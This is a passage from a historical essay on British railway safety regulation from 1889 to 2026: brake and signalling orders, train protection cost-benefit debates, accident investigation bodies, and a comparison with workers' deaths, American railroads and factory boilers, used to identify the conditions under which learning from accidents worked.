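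The defeat of the coupling clause suggests how much the disaster mattered. The same minister proposed it in the same session, the remedy was cheap and already in use, and the danger was just as familiar. Walter M'Laren, the MP for the railway town of Crewe, told the Commons that shunting crushed "a sad number of men" to death every year. But these men died one or two at a time, and nobody could say that a better coupling would have saved the children at Armagh. M'Laren blamed the defeat less on railway companies than on the owners of private wagons, who would have had to pay for new couplings. Hansard shows that Channing was still asking for a law in April 1899.

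### How the orders worked on poor and reluctant lines

The Board began by asking companies for their views. It sent a notice to the Festiniog Railway, a small slate line in Wales, on 24 October 1889, and the company applied for an exemption, according to the railway history site Festipedia (*Day Log/1889-10-24*). The company ran mixed trains, which carried goods and passengers together, with goods wagons in front of the carriages and 50 to 80 empty slate wagons behind. Its manager defended this arrangement in a letter, writing that the company thought it rather safer to have loaded wagons in front, according to a summary in Festipedia's *Day Log/1889-12-21*.

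Colonel Rich, an inspector, agreed with the company that brake pipes would not survive on the low wagons that went into the quarries, but thought that it should adopt the block system and put proper brakes on its passenger trains. The final order came in December 1890. It gave the company a year for the block system and another year for interlocking and brakes, at an estimated total cost of £2,000, according to Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14*.

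Mixed trains also delayed the orders for many of the largest companies. A continuous brake needs an unbroken pipe from the engine, so goods wagons without pipes had to go behind the carriages. In August 1890 Hicks Beach said that he had sent the inspectors to discuss this with the companies' general managers. He added that most companies were preparing to comply before receiving an order, according to Hansard.

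The company responsible for the Armagh disaster moved slowly even afterwards. During 1890 it put only 16 more of its 541 miles on the block system. At the end of that year it used the absolute system on 14 per cent of its double track and less than 9 per cent of its single track, and had met the inspectors' usual requirements for interlocking at 125 of 473 places. These figures, which Hicks Beach accepted in Hansard as substantially correct, are the best evidence that some companies needed compulsion.

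By then the Board had ordered the company to finish all three improvements within 18 months of 20 November 1890, and had allowed it to raise £60,220 for the work. Murphy's clause therefore helped a railway of more than 500 miles, not just the tiny lines Lord Morley had in mind.

The Highland Railway in northern Scotland held out longest. In February 1891 the Board gave it two and a half years to put goods wagons behind the carriages in its mixed trains. MPs from the region said that nearly half the service depended on mixed trains, and that scattered communities would lose many of these trains if the change went ahead. The company objected to paying for new sidings and brakes, which it said nearly 40 years of experience had proved unnecessary.

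Mundella, back in charge of the Board, replied that a collision on the line in 1892 might have killed many people. He said that every other company had generally complied, and he refused to excuse the Highland Railway from a duty that all the principal companies had willingly accepted. He offered to consider exemptions for particular trains but said that the company had never asked for one (Hansard, *Mixed Trains on the Highland Railway*).

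However, the Board extended the deadline from August to the end of December 1893, according to Hansard, and Mundella said he would enforce it. In August 1894 his successor, James Bryce, admitted that the company had made no effort to rearrange its trains, although the Board had agreed to let it run some mixed ones. Hansard reports that Bryce still hoped to avoid going to court. By 1901, according to a reply in Hansard, the Highland's order allowed a limited number of mixed trains on conditions, but an MP was still complaining about trains without a continuous brake throughout.

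### Did the Act change the industry?

The Act's block system requirement mainly affected companies that had been slow to adopt it. By 1885, companies reported using the system on most of their double track, and Byles writes that most of them had installed it early and voluntarily. The main exceptions were poor lines and much of Ireland.

The Act made a bigger difference to brakes. In 1889, about 40 per cent of the stock on English lines did not meet the Board's conditions, and the shares in Scotland and Ireland were probably higher. Some companies would have changed anyway, but others had spent 12 years fitting brakes that the Board had advised against. The historian Jack Simmons wrote that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking stopped in Britain once the companies had obeyed the Act.

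Byles called the Act "a new departure" because the state could now tell companies how to run lines that were already open. But Parliament let the Board order only three remedies. If its inspectors learned from an accident that a fourth was needed, the Board could require it only if another Act allowed it to. Byles thought the Board's control over working railways still depended as much on the companies' goodwill as on the law.

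## Did the railways ever earn lighter supervision?

British railways became far safer after 1889, but the state never clearly rewarded them with lighter supervision. It handed some of the checking to the industry in the 1990s, when it broke up and privatised British Rail, the state-owned operator, but took that task back after the Ladbroke Grove collision of 1999. The more lasting change was in how the state supervised. The Board of Trade had ordered companies to install particular equipment, whereas today's inspectors mainly judge how well each company manages its own risks.

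### Drivers who passed red signals

The equipment that the Board could order under the 1889 Act mostly guarded against signalmen's mistakes and trains that broke apart. It could not help if a driver missed a red signal altogether. In *The economics of railway safety* (2013), the transport researcher Andrew Evans writes that missing a red signal is very rare for any one driver but fairly common across a large railway, because drivers meet red signals so often.

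The Great Western Railway had a partial remedy by 1906, a ramp between the rails that set off a bell in the cab if the signal ahead was clear and a siren if it was not. Most other companies had no such system. In October 1952, after the state had taken over the whole network, an express passed a caution signal and two danger signals at Harrow and Wealdstone, in north-west London, and hit a local train. The accident killed 112 people, and ORR says it led to the introduction of the Automatic Warning System (AWS).

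AWS works much like the Great Western's device. A horn sounds in the cab as the train approaches a caution or danger signal, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button to acknowledge it. British Railways took decades to fit it. In December 1957, on a line near Lewisham in south London that did not yet have AWS, a driver missed caution signals in fog and 90 people died.

Victorian inspectors had blamed this sort of delay on directors who wouldn't spend the money. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the railway no longer had private shareholders. Evans's more general explanation is that a device may be worth its cost on a fast, busy line but not on a quiet one. Managers therefore work through a large network slowly, and preventable accidents continue on the parts they haven't reached.

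AWS also had weaknesses. According to Rail Engineer's *Issue 128* (2015), nobody had foreseen that a driver might acknowledge the warnings before a red signal and then drive on. A driver could also stop at a station between the warning and the signal, then start again on the guard's bell without checking whether the signal was still red. Staff could switch AWS off, too. An express running without it crashed at Southall, in west London, in 1997, and seven people died.

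### The price of train protection

By the late 1980s electronics offered a much better remedy. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) supervises a train's speed continuously and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast to stop at the next red signal. British Rail meant to install it everywhere and ran two large trials, which showed by 1994 that it worked but would cost a great deal for each life it saved.

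Evans compares the costs and safety benefits of ATP with those of two systems that governments did require:

| System | Cost | Value of safety benefits | Benefit for each pound or dollar spent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, Britain | £482 million | £57 million | 12p | Rejected in 1995 |
| Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), Britain | £550 million | £99 million | 18p | Required by law in 1999 |
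| Positive Train Control, United States | $13.2 billion | $674 million | 5 cents | Required by law in 2008 |

The two British costs are not directly comparable, because they are based on different price years and methods, and Evans thinks the ATP estimate was too low. The benefits are small mainly because drivers rarely make these mistakes. HSE advised that ATP across the network was not "reasonably practicable", and that the railways could save more lives by spending the money on other safety measures. In March 1995 the transport minister decided against network-wide ATP but expected the railways to develop a simpler system.

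The simpler system was TPWS, which applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It relies on equipment at selected places on the track rather than continuous monitoring. The industry installed it in 2002 and 2003, half a century after Harrow.

Other countries made a different choice about automatic train protection. In 2009 it covered 4 per cent of track in the United Kingdom, 47 per cent in France and 90 per cent in Germany. In the United States, Congress overrode the usual cost-benefit test after a collision in California killed 25 people.

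Evans is uneasy about such decisions. He understands why nobody wants to accept a preventable accident, but points out that this principle ignores cost. He also thinks British law encourages overspending, because it requires companies to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. That test comes from a 1949 court case, when a miner's widow had received £984. Officials now value preventing a death at about 60 times that sum in real terms, so Evans no longer sees a need to weight the comparison towards safety.

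His argument is a useful reminder that delay in fitting a known remedy is not always negligence. A railway that spends £10 to obtain £1 worth of safety has less to spend on other dangers. But his figures depend on past accident rates, and a single collision at speed can kill more people than such accidents kill in an average year. They also leave out the public's loss of confidence in the railways after a crash, which legislators may have been partly trying to prevent.

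### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a local train leaving Paddington, in London, passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and met an express coming the other way. The crash killed 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Despite these near misses, Railtrack, the private company that then owned the track and signals, had not solved the problem.

The government made the TPWS regulations, which required train protection, in August 1999, two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash but too late to protect the passengers. Officials and engineers had been working on the decision behind them for years, and the plan for a simpler system went back at least to 1995. These dates don't support ORR's claim that the inquiry into the crash led to the law, though the inquiry may have helped keep the installation on schedule.

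The regulations also did not cover every signal. The contents of the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), an industry document, list junction signals, buffer stops and speed restrictions among the places where the law required TPWS. They list signals on plain line, away from junctions, under a separate heading for places where the law did not require it.

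### When Railtrack judged its own customers

Privatisation divided British Rail's work among dozens of companies, with Railtrack owning the network and others running the trains. Rules made in 1994 required each company to write a safety case, a document identifying the dangers in its work and arguing that it has them under control. The idea came from the offshore oil industry, where Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had recommended it after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

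A safety case requires the operator to show that it is safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault. This has advantages on a railway, where managers know far more about their own trains than an inspector can. But somebody has to decide whether the operator's argument is good enough. HSE assessed Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack assessed those of the train companies.

Letting Railtrack judge the train companies' safety made some sense. It knew the network well and had good reason to keep dangerous trains off it, and the inspectorate had only about 30 inspectors. But Railtrack also made its money by charging these companies to use its tracks. And if its own signals were part of the danger, as at Ladbroke Grove, it was badly placed to judge whether a train company had dealt with that danger properly.

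Cullen also led the public inquiry into Ladbroke Grove. His first report, in 2001, criticised the inspectorate as well as Railtrack. He found that the inspectorate had too few resources, had not pursued known problems hard enough, and had trusted the companies too much. It had left them to sort out a signal with a bad record, though that record gave it no reason to think they had earned such trust.

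By then, at the end of 2000, the government had moved the decision on train companies' safety cases from Railtrack to HSE. In his second report Cullen recommended two new bodies, one to set the industry's safety standards independently of Railtrack and the other to investigate accidents. The first became the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) in 2003.

### A separate accident investigator

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) began work in October 2005. For 165 years before that, the inspectors who approved and oversaw the railways had also investigated their accidents. They were often frank about the companies' failings but found it harder to be frank about their own. One inspector, Yolland, sat on the Tay Bridge inquiry although he had advised the bridge's engineer about wind. After the Ladbroke Grove crash, it took an outside judge to identify the inspectorate's own slowness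 as one of the failings.

RAIB looks for causes and does not prosecute or decide who is liable. That should make it easier for a driver or signaller to admit a mistake, though they know others may still bring charges. After a collision near Bedford in June 2026, ORR (2026) announced a separate investigation under health and safety law, alongside those of RAIB and the police.

Like the Victorian inspectors, RAIB can't order a company to do anything. The difference is that it normally addresses its recommendations to ORR, which must see that companies consider them and then report back on what they have done. ORR also has legal powers if a company ignores a serious risk.

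The new system is more thorough than the old one but much slower. Two passenger trains collided near Talerddig, in mid-Wales, on 21 October 2024, and RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) appeared 20 months later. A Victorian inspector would have reported within about three weeks. But RAIB also publishes early findings, and released its first account of the Bedford collision within five days.

RAIB also investigates events in which nobody was hurt. In late 2026 it had recently published a report on a near miss with a worker at Washwood Heath, in Birmingham, and was examining a "wrong side failure" of a train control system near Welshpool. A wrong side failure leaves equipment in a dangerous state instead of stopping the trains.

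### Safety certificates and maturity grades

New regulations replaced the safety case in 2006. According to ORR's *Our Health and Safety policy, strategy and statutory work*, an operator must maintain a safety management system, meaning its arrangements for finding and controlling risks. It must also hold a certificate or authorisation that ORR has approved. A certificate lasts up to five years, and ORR can revoke it if the operator no longer meets the conditions.

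The same regulations largely ended the oldest form of strict supervision, the inspector's approval of new works. The operator of a new tram line or metro now appoints an independent expert to check the design. On the main line, ORR still authorises new infrastructure and trains but relies on outside assessors for much of the technical work. Inspectors therefore do less themselves, but the change came from a new European system of railway law and would have happened whether or not Britain's safety record was good.

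The closest modern equivalent of earned trust is the Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3). Inspectors compare a company's safety management with written descriptions of five levels, from "ad hoc" to "excellence". They grade many subjects separately, so a company can score well on planning work and poorly on looking after its bridges.

The only practical effect of a good grade is that ORR can take it into account when deciding where to send inspectors and what they should examine, so a well-run company may see less of them. The grade brings no legal privileges. The company still needs its certificate and must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can still enter and stop dangerous work. Because the grade confers no right to be left alone, ORR can easily lower it at the next assessment, or inspect the company more closely after an accident or a bad visit.

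There is good reason to grade companies on their management instead of their accidents, because fatal train accidents are now so rare that most companies could go for decades without one, whether they were careful or merely lucky. But a company may manage safety better on paper than in practice. In his *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025–26, Richard Hines complained that companies too often show that safety arrangements exist without showing that staff carry them out. He used RM3 assessments alongside evidence from inspections and investigations, not as a substitute for it.

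### The accident rate since 1967

The best long series of figures comes from Evans (2020), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, which covers fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019. This table combines his five-year periods and leaves out collisions with road vehicles, which he counts separately:

| Period | Fatal train accidents | Accidents per billion train-kilometres | Accidents that ATP could have prevented |
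|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–76 | 39 | 8.8 | 16 |
| 1977–86 | 21 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 1987–96 | 16 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 1997–2006 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2007–19 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Evans estimates that the rate fell by 7.4 per cent a year, halving about every nine years. For 2019, he estimates about one fatal train accident every six years.

Train protection explains only part of the fall. Most of it came before TPWS, and accidents that no such system could have prevented fell just as steeply, from 23 in the first decade to two in 1997–2006. TPWS does seem to have prevented the accidents it was meant for. There were eight of these in the 15 years to 2001 and none in the next 18, although trains ran more miles.

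Many people feared that privatisation would make the railways more dangerous. In his 2013 paper Evans tested this by extending British Rail's downward trend to 1994–2003. On that basis he expected 10.8 fatal train accidents, and there were nine. He considers this strong evidence against the view that privatisation made the railways more dangerous, but he doesn't claim that it made them safer.

"Strong" is too confident a word for train accidents alone. The numbers are so small that a fairly large deterioration would fall within the margin of error. More people also died in train accidents than the trend implied, because Ladbroke Grove was unusually severe. His figures for other fatal accidents, such as trains striking people, are more convincing: 209 against an expected 319.

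The trend provides little evidence for or against supervision. The accident rate fell under both British Rail and private companies, and with 30 inspectors as well as with 100. The quarter-century of improvement up to 1994 took place under supervision, so it could not show what would happen with less, although someone could have cited it to argue that the railways had earned lighter treatment.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

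Evans's figures stop just before the run of good years ended. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* notes that there had been no fatal train accident for 13 years before August 2020, when a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland. The train had hit stones that heavy rain had washed onto the track, and three people died.

One passenger died at Talerddig in 2024. Cambrian News' *Rail investigators hope lessons will be learned following fatal train crash* (2026) reports that four others suffered serious injuries and that RAIB made nine recommendations. The line had the European Train Control System, which is more advanced than TPWS, but the rails were slippery, and a system that applies the brakes can't make the wheels grip.

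The Bedford collision is the most troubling, because the railways had spent a century and a half trying to prevent accidents like it. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* reports the investigators' finding that on 19 June 2026 a London-bound train stopped unexpectedly near Elstow after its emergency brakes came on automatically. The signal behind it correctly showed red, but the next train passed it at about 58 miles an hour and was still accelerating. Its driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at about 76 miles an hour, and the train was still doing about 50 when it hit. The driver died, and more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on board the two trains were injured.

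The second train gained another 18 miles an hour after passing the red signal, so no automatic system had stopped it. If this was an ordinary plain-line signal, the 1999 regulations did not require TPWS there. In Evans's data, the last fatal accident in which a train passed a red signal and hit another ahead of it on the same track was in the 1980s, which is a reason for that choice. The journalist Paul Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings* that the investigators found a series of missed warnings and unrecognised alarms. They have not yet explained why the driver passed the signal.

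At the rate Evans estimated for 2019, Britain should have had about one fatal train accident between the start of 2020 and the end of 2026. It has had at least three. That is a reason not to assume that the rate is still falling, but it isn't good evidence that the railways have become more dangerous, because chance alone would produce three or more about one time in eight. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* describes the railways as "statistically ever-safer", though RAIB investigated a relatively high number of fatal accidents that year.

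Hines reported that results were broadly stable in 2025–26 but that companies' control of risk was not yet good enough. He was most critical about trains exceeding speed limits, writing that the industry understood the causes well but had still been too slow to act. Tyler and Yolland had made much the same complaint about the block system.

### Was supervision relaxed, redirected or increased?

Supervision of the railways increased overall, and much of it was redirected. In 1889 Parliament let the Board of Trade order three remedies on passenger lines. Today the Office of Rail and Road can act against almost any serious risk on a working railway, has many more inspectors than the Board had, and must approve any company before it can run trains. The state acquired most of these powers while accidents were becoming rarer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a good record earned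 lighter supervision.

Railtrack's role in the 1990s and the loss of direct approval of new works in 2006 did make supervision lighter, for a time or in part. The first change came with privatisation and the second with European law, and the safety record does not seem to have been the reason for either.

RM3 comes closer to earned trust, but it depends on the supervision it reduces, because ORR must inspect a company before grading it.

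The system may soon change again, because the government is bringing track and many passenger trains together in a new public body, Great British Railways. ORR expects the Railways Bill of November 2025 to significantly affect its own responsibilities. Ministers argue that the Bill will simplify management and make accountability clearer, while ORR has warned that the reform must not weaken existing protections.

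## Which conditions made learning from accidents work?

Learning from railway accidents worked best when seven conditions were all met: accidents were reported, the harm was limited, the cause could be traced, the investigation was independent, the findings were shared, the remedy lasted, and there was pressure to act. Only some of these conditions were met for accidents to railway workers, who kept dying in the same few ways for decades.

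No Victorian official wrote this list. It comes from comparing the accidents that led to changes with the ones that didn't.

| Condition | What it means | How it helps | Railway evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Operators tell an outside body about accidents, including those that hurt nobody | Investigators hear of each accident and can count which kinds recur | Galton could show that 16 collisions in 1856 were between trains following each other |
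| Bounded harm | Even the worst accident does limited damage | People can correct a mistake and try again | Armagh killed about 80 people, but the rest of the network kept running |
| Traceable cause | Investigators can work out what led to the accident | The remedy fits the cause | Hutchinson repeated the Armagh journey with the same engine |
| Independent investigation | The investigator does not answer to the operator | He can blame managers and equipment as well as staff | Tyler put the company's own system first among the causes at Clayton Tunnel |
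| Shared findings | Other operators and the public can read the report | One company's accident can prevent another's | From 1871 the Board had to publish its inspectors' accident reports |
| Lasting remedy | The change still works when staff are tired, new or forgetful | Protection doesn't fade with the memory of the accident | Interlocking stops a signalman from pulling the wrong lever |
| Pressure to act | Law, compensation or publicity makes it costly to refuse | Operators stop putting off remedies they already know about | The Highland Railway delayed for years even under a legal order |

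A remedy can also stop being useful because the technology has changed, but this was seldom a problem for the Victorians. Trains in 1889 still worked much as they had in 1857, so the block system was still as good a remedy for collisions.

The effect of pressure is easiest to judge where most of the other conditions were already in place. American trains had a cord that people in the carriages could pull to alert the driver, but British trains did not. In 1857 the Board of Trade sent the companies a circular about 26 cases in four years in which some such device would probably have prevented an accident or made it less serious. Adams writes that the managers ignored it because none of these cases had killed many people. The Board tried again in 1864, three weeks after a murder in a railway carriage had alarmed the public. In 1868 Parliament made a means of communication compulsory, an early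 exception to its usual practice of not regulating how trains were run.

Even then the cord was a poor remedy. In 1878 a prisoner jumped from the window of a train near Sheffield and hung by one foot for two miles. Passengers tried the cord repeatedly but could not get the guards' attention.

### Why people learned less from workers' deaths

Railway workers are the best test of the conditions, because they dealt with the same companies, trains and inspectors as passengers did. In the 1886 debate recorded in Hansard, Mundella said that 6,584 workers had been killed and 26,012 injured in 11 years. That is about 600 deaths a year, at a time when train accidents killed about 20 passengers a year.

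Mundella also gave much smaller figures of 46 workers killed in 1874 and 13 in 1884. He didn't explain the difference, but the smaller figures make sense only if they count deaths in train accidents, such as collisions. If so, those deaths fell by about 70 per cent in ten years, and workers gained from the new signals and brakes much as passengers did.

Most workers died in other ways, usually one at a time. Trains ran them down, or wagons crushed them between the buffers during coupling or uncoupling. The total fell much more slowly, from 788 in 1874 to 582 in 1899, according to Esbester's *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (2006), although the companies employed more people by then.

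Adams explained this kind of difference at the start of his book. He thought people tolerated almost any loss of life, and learned very little from it, if the deaths were customary and out of sight. Railway disasters were an exception because the public, the courts and inventors all took notice. His explanation fits the workers well, but they also lacked things other than publicity.

Reporting was incomplete. Under the 1840 Act, some companies had sent the Board no accident figures, and others seem to have assumed that it wanted figures only for passengers. The 1871 Act was meant to correct this, but the recorded number of injuries rose when the official definition of an accident became tighter in 1895 and 1906, so companies had been leaving some injuries out.

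Few of these accidents were investigated independently. The state appointed two inspectors for workers' casualties in the 1890s, but there were far too many casualties for them to examine each one. For the rest, officials relied on the companies' explanations. Between 1900 and 1939 the companies blamed workers' carelessness for more than 95 per cent of casualties, while the state's investigators blamed it for about 90 per cent.

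Those percentages depend on what an investigator accepts as a cause. Esbester quotes a 1927 official report on a railwayman called Miller, who had been run down by a train. The inspector concluded that Miller had failed to keep a good lookout and had started work away from his colleague, in a place where danger was likely, but did not ask why the job required a man to work there.

Tyler had asked that sort of question at Rhyl and Clayton Tunnel. According to Channing, he had also rejected the theory that railway workers suffered mainly from their own recklessness. The workers agreed, and their petition to the Royal Commission of 1874–77 listed long hours and too few staff among the possible causes.

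Managers often knew about unsafe methods and let them continue as long as the work got done, Esbester says in an interview for *Parallel tracks*, a Flight Safety Australia article on what aviation can learn from railways. When something went wrong, he says, the company turned to its rule book, which was so complicated that the worker had almost certainly broken some rule. Phil Barker, a rail safety consultant, says in the same article that railways still sack workers after accidents, and that this makes it harder to find the underlying causes.

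Remedies for the coupling accidents existed. Railway workers raised £500 among themselves as a prize for the best safety coupling and tested the entries at Nine Elms in London. Channing told the Commons that one of the satisfactory designs would cost £1 a wagon. He said companies were prepared to spend £3 10s. on an electric alarm to reassure first-class passengers about a murderer who might appear once in 20 years.

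But a new coupling was useful only if most wagons had it, and the railway companies couldn't make private owners, such as coal mines with large fleets, pay for the change.

Injured workers also had little hope of compensation. Passengers could sue, but the courts generally held that a worker had accepted the risks of his job, including the carelessness of his coworkers. Companies therefore had much less financial reason to prevent the deaths of workers than those of passengers.

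### The laws of 1893 and 1900

Esbester finds no Act specifically about railway workers' safety before 1893, when Parliament limited their hours. Some had been working 14 hours a day or more. The Act's supporters presented it as a protection for passengers, who were at risk if a signalman or driver was exhausted, and this created pressure for reform that workers' own deaths had not.

The Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act of 1900 let the Board of Trade make general rules or give specific orders for railway workers' safety, a much more flexible power than the list of three remedies in the 1889 Act. By then the companies had fewer representatives in Parliament and the unions had more influence. Compensation for injuries at work had also become automatic in 1897. In 1898 the Great Western Railway paid workers and passengers less than £8,600 in total compensation. In 1913 it paid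 workers just under £32,000, about six times what it paid passengers.

The companies got the Bill weakened before it passed, then were slow to make the changes it led to. In 1900 Parliament recognised that the brakes on goods wagons needed to change. The rules did not appear until 1911, and they gave the largest owners up to 20 years to comply. Companies then obtained extensions until war broke out in 1939, when the government suspended the rules.

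Efforts to make couplings safer were even less successful. In 1906 the Board set up a committee to test safety appliances, with one member each from the Board, the unions and the companies. By December 1907 the committee had decided that automatic couplings were impracticable for existing wagons and that extensive trials would have no value. Esbester thinks the companies probably influenced this decision, though he admits this would be difficult to prove.

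In 1913 the railway companies began the Safety Movement, a campaign that used magazine articles, photographs and later films to show workers safe and unsafe ways of doing their jobs. It was cheap and left the working system unchanged. The campaign persuaded officials, and in 1922 the Ministry of Transport wrote that improvement could come only from teaching the men "personal carefulness". Parliament passed no further law aimed specifically at railway workers' safety before 1939.

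Esbester thinks that inspectors and managers saw the problem in the same way, not that the companies had captured their regulator. Sir Arthur Yorke, the chief inspector, retired in 1913 and joined the Great Western's board the next year. If Esbester is right, a rule against inspectors having worked for a railway company is not enough, because an inspector with no financial tie to a company may still share its assumptions about who causes accidents.

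It is hard to tell how much the campaign helped. The companies said casualties were falling, but an anonymous writer in the *Railway Gazette* complained in 1927 that accidents had increased year after year. Longer-term figures are also hard to interpret. Esbester counts 16,166 workers killed or injured in 1899 and more than 29,700 in 1913, but the tighter definition of 1906 explains some of the increase.

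### Railroads in the United States

On 26 August 1871 an express ran into the back of a slower train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 people and injuring 57. Adams, then one of the Massachusetts railroad commissioners, found fault with almost everything the company did. It had a telegraph but did not rely on it to direct trains. The express had only hand brakes, and the lamps on the train ahead were too dim.

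State railroad commissions had not usually dealt with such matters. Crafts explains in *Ten Years' Working of the Massachusetts Railroad Commission* that the older ones had very limited powers, mostly over where and how companies built their lines. Adams relied on publicity, using his accident reports to promote the Westinghouse brake and the Miller platform, an improved way of joining carriages that made them less likely to crush one another in a collision.

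Many managers protested that their own equipment was better, but they changed it fairly quickly. A year after the accident, 93 locomotives and 415 cars in Massachusetts had train brakes. Two years after that, 313 locomotives and 997 cars had them, and by 1877 the commissioners said the brake was generally adopted. The share of cars with Miller platforms rose from half in 1873 to 94 per cent in 1878. In Britain, companies were still fitting unsatisfactory brakes in the late 1880s.

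Adams thought the companies dared not refuse. The Revere accident had cost the railroad more than half a million dollars, and a smaller line might not have survived such a bill. Adams also reported that in the seven years after Revere, only two of some 230 million passengers had died from causes beyond their control. That figure makes the reforms look more effective than they were, because the seven years end just before an accident at Wollaston killed 21 people in October 1878. The Wollaston line had electric signals, but to save money the company had not connected them to the switch where the train derailed.

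Like the British companies, Adams explained accidents differently when the victims were workers. He had attributed Revere to the company's whole way of operating, but he attributed most workers' deaths to foolhardiness. He described how brakemen on goods trains had to ride on the roofs of cars that barely cleared the bridges. Massachusetts made the companies hang warning guards before low bridges, to give anyone on the roof a sharp tap. The brakemen found the taps so annoying that they destroyed the guards, and the state then made that a crime. Adams took this as proof of how hard it was to protect such men from themselves. It is also an example of a remedy that failed because nobody had designed it for the men who had to work with it.

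The country as a whole had no reliable accident figures. Adams had to estimate the number of passengers and took his national accident totals from a trade journal. Later, in 1907, nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others died on American railroads, according to *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010).

Couplings allow a more direct comparison with Britain. In 1893 Congress passed a Safety Appliances Act that required automatic couplings and train brakes, although the companies delayed there too. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, an online article, gives these death rates for each thousand workers:

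| Workers and cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway workers, all causes | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| American railroad workers, all causes | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British train crews and shunters, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| American train crews, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |

The American death rate from coupling fell by 55 per cent and the British rate by 21 per cent. Three years of figures can't prove that the law caused the difference, but the difference is what one would expect if it had. Yet the overall American death rate hardly changed, so a good remedy for coupling accidents did little about other dangers.

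American railroads also began safety campaigns after 1900, partly to discourage further regulation. The better campaigns involved workers and also changed equipment, and death rates fell substantially up to the Second World War. After 1955, workplace safety worsened for two decades, partly because many of these programmes had decayed. A safety programme that depends on people's commitment can work for a long time, but someone has to maintain it.

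### Steam boilers in factories

Britain left the safety of factory boilers mostly to owners and private inspectors. High-pressure boilers spread quickly in the early nineteenth century, and many of their operators did not understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 486 deaths from explosions in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. From 1863 to 1868, boilers killed 390 people, while 244 railway passengers died.

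Several conditions for learning from boiler explosions were missing. Owners did not have to report explosions, and the usual investigation was a coroner's inquest, which had the same weaknesses Galton had found on the railways. The engineer Sir William Fairbairn complained that most witnesses knew even less about boilers than the jurors, and the verdict was nearly always accidental death. In 1869 jurors near Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner had no authority to pay for one. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each thought boilers were the other's responsibility.

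In 1855 Fairbairn and a group of manufacturers founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers for 30 shillings a year each. One of its aims was to remove any excuse for government inspection. Insurance companies began offering a similar service in 1859. An insurer had a reason to find dangerous boilers, because it lost money if it missed one, but that reason was weak when little money was at stake. Owners often insured a boiler for only about £100 in order to get it inspected cheaply, and the insurer sometimes didn't inspect it at all.

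Inspected boilers had a good record, perhaps partly because careful firms were more likely to join inspection schemes. But in 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and they had no power to shut one down. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy, but some owners kept using boilers that insurers had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results. Bartrip concludes that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions" because it was voluntary.

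A Commons committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871 but rejected it, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible. The chairman of the Commons committee was also on the Manchester association's committee. In 1882 Parliament required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them, but it still did not require inspection.

By then boiler explosions were already killing fewer people. Bartrip's figures work out at 71 deaths a year in the 1860s, 51 in 1878–81 and 31 in 1882–85, although the use of steam power was growing. He offers several explanations without choosing between them, including private inspection, more careful staff, better medical care and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880. Manufacturers had also replaced wrought iron with stronger steel and improved their riveting. If better materials caused most of the decline,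 accident inquiries contributed little to it.

### Which conditions look necessary?

Reporting and a traceable cause are necessary almost by definition, since nobody can learn from an accident they haven't heard of or can't explain. But safety can improve without them if engineers build a better product for other reasons, as seems to have happened with the boilers.

Lasting remedies such as interlocking and automatic brakes are also hard to replace with posters and warnings, which may make people more careful for a while but leave the danger in place.

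Companies always needed some pressure, but it could come from different sources. In Massachusetts, public criticism and the fear of large damages achieved what required an Act of Parliament in Britain. William Galt, a member of the Royal Commission of 1874, doubted that compensation would usually be enough, because companies saved more by not buying safety equipment than they lost in an occasional accident. Costs as large as those of the Revere accident were much harder to treat as a normal expense.

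Other arrangements could only partly replace independent investigation. Insurers could judge a boiler without relying on its owner's opinion, but they could lose customers by being strict. Sharing findings mattered most on the railways, where dozens of companies faced the same dangers. A company could learn something from its own records, but unless it shared what it found, its competitors would have to go through a similar accident to learn the same lesson.

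Harm was bounded in all of these cases. A collision could kill everyone in several carriages, and an exploding boiler could bring down a mill, but neither could destroy the industry or the country. We therefore can't tell from this history whether the other six conditions would be enough for a technology that could do much greater harm.

The rest of the inference is weak too, because there are seven conditions and only a handful of cases, all from two countries that shared inventions and ideas. Several conditions also tended to appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. In Britain, for example, a disaster that killed many passengers brought a thorough investigation, wide publicity and pressure on the company all at once.

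Explanations based on pressure can also become circular. If a company acts, we can say that the pressure was strong enough, and if it doesn't, that the pressure was too weak. Bartrip makes this objection to MacDonagh's theory that Victorian governments intervened when conditions became "intolerable". Any conditions that didn't lead to reform count as tolerable by definition, so no example could disprove the theory. To avoid the same mistake, we have to measure pressure before we know the result, by asking what the law allows, what an accident would cost the company and who will hear about it.

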